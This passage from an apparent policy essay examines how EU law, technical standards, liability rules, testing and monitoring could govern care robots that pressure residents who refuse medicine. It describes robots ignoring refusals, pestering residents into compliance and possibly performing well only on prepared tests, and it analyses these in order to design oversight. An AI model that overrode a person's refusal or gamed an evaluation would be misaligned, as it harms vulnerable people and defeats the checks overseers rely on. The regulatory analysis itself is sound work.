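The Australian inspectors also judged homes, not products. A team spent an average of six and a half hours in each home and relied heavily on what residents told it. A manufacturer that sells one robot model to hundreds of homes needs to know before the sale what "respect" requires. A standard of respect is therefore easier to apply to the home that uses a robot than to its manufacturer. An existing dignity standard might need only a small change to cover robots, such as rewording the Australian standard's reference to staff.

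### What European law requires

European law regulates a robot's physical safety in detail and its manners hardly at all. The main provisions take effect at different times.

| Law | Applies from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: bans | 2 February 2025 | No harmful manipulation, and no harmful exploitation of age or disability |
| AI Act: transparency | 2 August 2026 | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI |
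| Product Liability Directive | Products sold after 8 December 2026 | Manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects, even without fault |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Safe design, with some attention to psychological stress |
| AI Act: listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | Risk management, record-keeping and human oversight |
| AI Act: high-risk products | 2 August 2028 | The same duties, for example for some medical devices |

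At the end of December 2026, a care robot in the European Union will be subject to the bans, the transparency duty and, in countries that have passed the necessary laws, the new liability rules. The older machinery directive will still cover its physical safety.

The bans are unlikely to help the patient who refuses medicine. They cover AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age or disability, in a way that distorts their behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Repeated polite reminders are not obviously manipulative, and taking a useful drug may do the patient no harm. The patient objects that the robot ignored a refusal, which can be wrong even when it causes no harm.

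The high-risk duties would give a regulator more rules to enforce, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps to determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. AI meant only for user assistance or convenience no longer counts as having a safety function, and the provider decides what the AI is meant for. A manufacturer might therefore keep a robot's conversational software from being classed as a safety component by selling it as a convenience.

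Software still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger somebody's health. A robot that failed to report a refused dose of insulin might fall under the duties, while one that repeatedly reminded a resident to take vitamins would not. The exact boundary is unsettled, and the Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

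A more morally sensitive robot could face stricter law than an insensitive one. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes emotion recognition. A robot that used a patient's face and voice to tell a frightened refusal from a considered one would probably be on that list, while a robot that did not detect the patient's fear would not. There are good reasons to regulate machines that infer feelings, since they can be inaccurate and intrusive, but a manufacturer could avoid the extra duties by leaving emotion recognition out of its robot.

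A manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk model before the duties begin may also keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

### Machines that respond "appropriately"

Machinery law comes closest to requiring robots to follow social norms. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to remove hazards through design where they can, then add protective devices, and only then rely on warnings. This order favours a robot with a weak arm over one with a strong arm and a rule against using its strength. The regulation excludes machinery specially designed for the police.

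One clause covers machines that work with some autonomy and whose behaviour evolves. Where relevant, they must respond to people "adequately and appropriately", for example through words, gestures and facial expressions, and must tell operators clearly what they are going to do and why. The Braithwaites would call this a standard, and an inspector could in principle use it against a robot that kept pestering somebody.

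But the clause belongs to a section on reducing strain on the operator. The regulation defines an operator as anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. A resident refusing a pill is probably not an operator, so the robot might have to explain its plan to the nurse but not to the resident. Another clause mentions the psychological stress of interacting with a machine, but it appears among the requirements on moving parts. The regulation also defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so humiliation alone would not count.

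The European Union's Machinery Regulation also restricts robots that learn norms on the job. It forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A robot could still learn that residents prefer to take their pills after breakfast, but it could not lawfully learn from hurried nurses that holding somebody's wrist is acceptable.

The AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply directly to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a machine. Instead, the European Union's 2026 amendments require the Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. But the AI Act's duties will apply directly to some medical devices.

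A robot is a medical device in EU law if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as monitoring or treating a disease. Two robots that give identical reminders can therefore come under different laws if one manufacturer calls the reminders treatment and the other calls them help around the home. Medical-device law requires clinical evidence of benefit, but that evidence may be a poor guide to whether a robot treats patients with respect. It could show that more patients took their medicine, even if the robot achieved this by pestering them until they gave in.

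China has tried to regulate how AI services converse with users. The December 2025 draft of its 2026 rules on human-like AI services would have required services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and banned them from imitating an elderly user's relatives. An inspector could easily check compliance with both rules, but a companion robot could follow them and still spend nearly two hours persuading a resident to take a pill.

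### What the technical standards test

Technical standards are documents in which engineers and other specialists agree on how to design or test a product. If a machine meets a standard that the Commission has recognised for this purpose, EU law presumes that the machine is safe in the respects the standard covers. The people who write the standards can therefore decide much of what a word like "appropriately" means in practice.

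Three well-known standards are relevant to care robots. ISO 13482 covers physical hazards, such as collisions, falls and batteries, for personal care robots, including those that carry people or help them move. Its revision extends it to service robots more widely. BS 8611 is a British guide for designers on identifying ethical hazards, such as deception, loss of privacy and excessive attachment, and reducing them as they would physical ones. IEEE 7000 describes a process for asking the people affected what they value and turning their answers into design requirements.

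None of the three sets a minimum standard for how a robot responds when somebody refuses help. A company that followed IEEE 7000 could show that it had consulted residents, but its robot might still treat them badly. The consultation records would still help an inspector see whose norms the designers had asked about and which objections they had rejected. Ng and Kasneci propose their cross-cultural audit for robots before they go into use, but it does not cover refusals either.

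### Who answers for the robot

If a robot does treat somebody badly, there may be a responsibility gap. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued for this in 2004, roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame somebody for what a machine did only if they could have foreseen or controlled it.
2. The manufacturer of a machine that learns may be unable to foresee what it will do.
3. The person using the machine may be unable to control it.
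4. Sometimes, therefore, nobody can fairly take the blame.

The second premise is weaker than it looks. A manufacturer may be unable to predict that its robot will pressure a particular patient on a particular night, but it can easily foresee that a robot rewarded for delivering doses will pressure someone. The company also chooses to sell an unpredictable machine to a ward full of frightened people, and it can be held responsible for that choice. The care-home residents in the Finnish interviews had little trouble naming a responsible person.

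A more common problem is that many people each contribute a little to the harm. The doctor gave an order, the hospital chose the settings, the manufacturer trained the software and a nurse ignored an alert. Each can blame the others, and the patient may be unable to find out who did what.

Strict liability makes this less important because the manufacturer must pay even without proof of fault. The new Product Liability Directive imposes it for defective products, including AI and other software, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. Claimants can recover damages for psychological harm. HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that they also get better access to evidence, and that courts may presume a product was defective or caused the damage unless the company shows otherwise.

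Less than four months before the deadline, Baird (2026) counted three member states that had written the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) names them as Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania.

Strict liability works well for a broken wrist but poorly for a patient whom a robot has pressured into taking a harmless drug. The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, and a product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A patient who felt humiliated for an afternoon would probably have no claim. Compensation also does not establish who behaved wrongly, which may be what the patient most wants to know.

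An event recorder could help to answer that question. In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on flight recorders. In the case of the refused medicine, it would need to store what the patient said, what the robot took it to mean, which actions were available, which one the robot chose and whom it told. It should store these as separate entries and not rely on an explanation that an LLM writes afterwards.

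The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires something similar but much narrower. Machines with evolving behaviour must record the decisions of their software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for a year. The record is only for showing the authorities, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies with the regulation. Patients have no right to it under that law. It is unclear whether a court could order a company to hand it over under the new liability rules. A fuller recorder would help patients more, but it would also store private conversations at the bedside, so a hospital would need strict limits on who could listen to them.

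Hospitals could also name a human supervisor for each robot. This would give patients somebody to ask and the supervisor a reason to pay attention, but it fails if the supervisor has no time to supervise. At nine refusals a day in each home and five minutes per refusal, as in the earlier example, a supervisor covering ten homes would spend seven and a half hours a day on refusals alone. If she missed one, she would take the blame for somebody else's staffing decision. A law that requires a named supervisor should therefore also limit how many robots one person may supervise, and give that person the power to switch them off.

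### Scenario tests before sale

Regulators could require robots to pass staged encounters before sale. Actors would play residents who refuse politely, angrily, silently or in confusion, and a panel of residents, nurses and relatives would judge the robot's response. This could expose bad conduct before it harms a real resident, and every manufacturer would face the same test. It would be especially good at catching gross failures, such as a robot that takes hold of someone's arm.

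Passing a test of reasonable size does not show that failures are rare. If a robot handles 300 independent scenarios without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, the home with nine refusals a day would have about 33 failures among its 3,285 refusals a year. To show that it would fail no more than about once a year, the robot would have to handle nearly 10,000 scenarios without a mistake, and those scenarios would have to resemble real refusals.

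The robot may also change after the test. Under the Machinery Regulation, a modification counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and it requires new guards or protection. A planned software update that made a robot more insistent would not qualify. A regulator who relied on scenario tests would need a separate rule requiring a new test whenever an update changed how the robot treats people.

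To find out whether such tests work, researchers could put ten robot models through the scenarios and then place them in care homes for three months. Observers who did not know the scores would rate how each model treated residents. If the models that scored best also behaved best in the homes, the tests would be worth requiring. If the two rankings were very different, passing would mainly show that a manufacturer had prepared for the test.

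### Monitoring after sale

Monitoring can reveal problems that no test designer thought of, lets people on each ward judge the robot by their own norms, and covers later updates. The Commission must add duties to machinery law that include monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

Its main weakness is that it depends on somebody noticing and reporting the harm. Suppose a robot in one home wrongly pressures residents after 5 per cent of their refusals, and one in 20 of those pressured complains. In a second home with the same number of refusals, the robot does this twice as often, but the residents are frailer and only one in 100 complains. If the first home received eight complaints a year, the second would receive about three. A regulator who counted complaints would investigate the first robot, even though it wrongly pressures residents half as often.

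Inspectors could avoid this mistake by reviewing a random sample of encounters and talking to residents in private, including those who never complain. They should also check for themselves whether a home has fixed a problem. In one American study that Braithwaite and Braithwaite describe, two teams returned after four months to check violations they had agreed on. The state inspectors judged that homes had corrected 96 per cent of them, while the independent team judged that they had corrected 71 per cent.

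A fair trial would randomly assign some homes to sampled reviews and others to complaints alone. After a year, the same outside observers would visit all of them. Monitoring would be working if residents in the reviewed homes experienced less pressure, even if those homes recorded more problems, because the increase might only mean that inspectors had started to look.

### Limits on the robot's role

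A regulator can also limit what a robot may do. It might let robots carry medicine and report refusals, but leave persuasion to people and forbid force. An inspector can measure the strength of a robot's arm and check which rooms it can enter without settling disputes about what counts as respectful. The European Union's Machinery Regulation already supports this approach by prohibiting machines with evolving behaviour from acting beyond their defined task and movement space.

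Role limits are much less effective for speech. A robot that may chat but may not persuade could tell a resident that her daughter worries when she misses a dose. The remark might be pressure or ordinary conversation, and the regulator would again need a standard to decide which. Limits can also cause neglect, and not only when somebody falls at night. If the robot may not persuade residents and the home cannot afford more nurses, the persuading may not get done.

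A regulator could test a limit on what robots may say by comparing homes where robots only report refusals with similar homes where they may also give reasons and ask again. Researchers would count missed doses of essential drugs, residents who felt pressured, and the time nurses spent. The limit would be justified if it reduced pressure without increasing dangerous missed doses. If residents missed essential doses because no nurse came, the regulator would have to require more staff or let the robot say more.

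Regulators can forbid robots from using force on staffed wards without waiting for that experiment. Regulating what robots say is harder. Care homes could start by applying their existing dignity standards to robots as well as staff, with inspectors asking residents whether the robots meet them.
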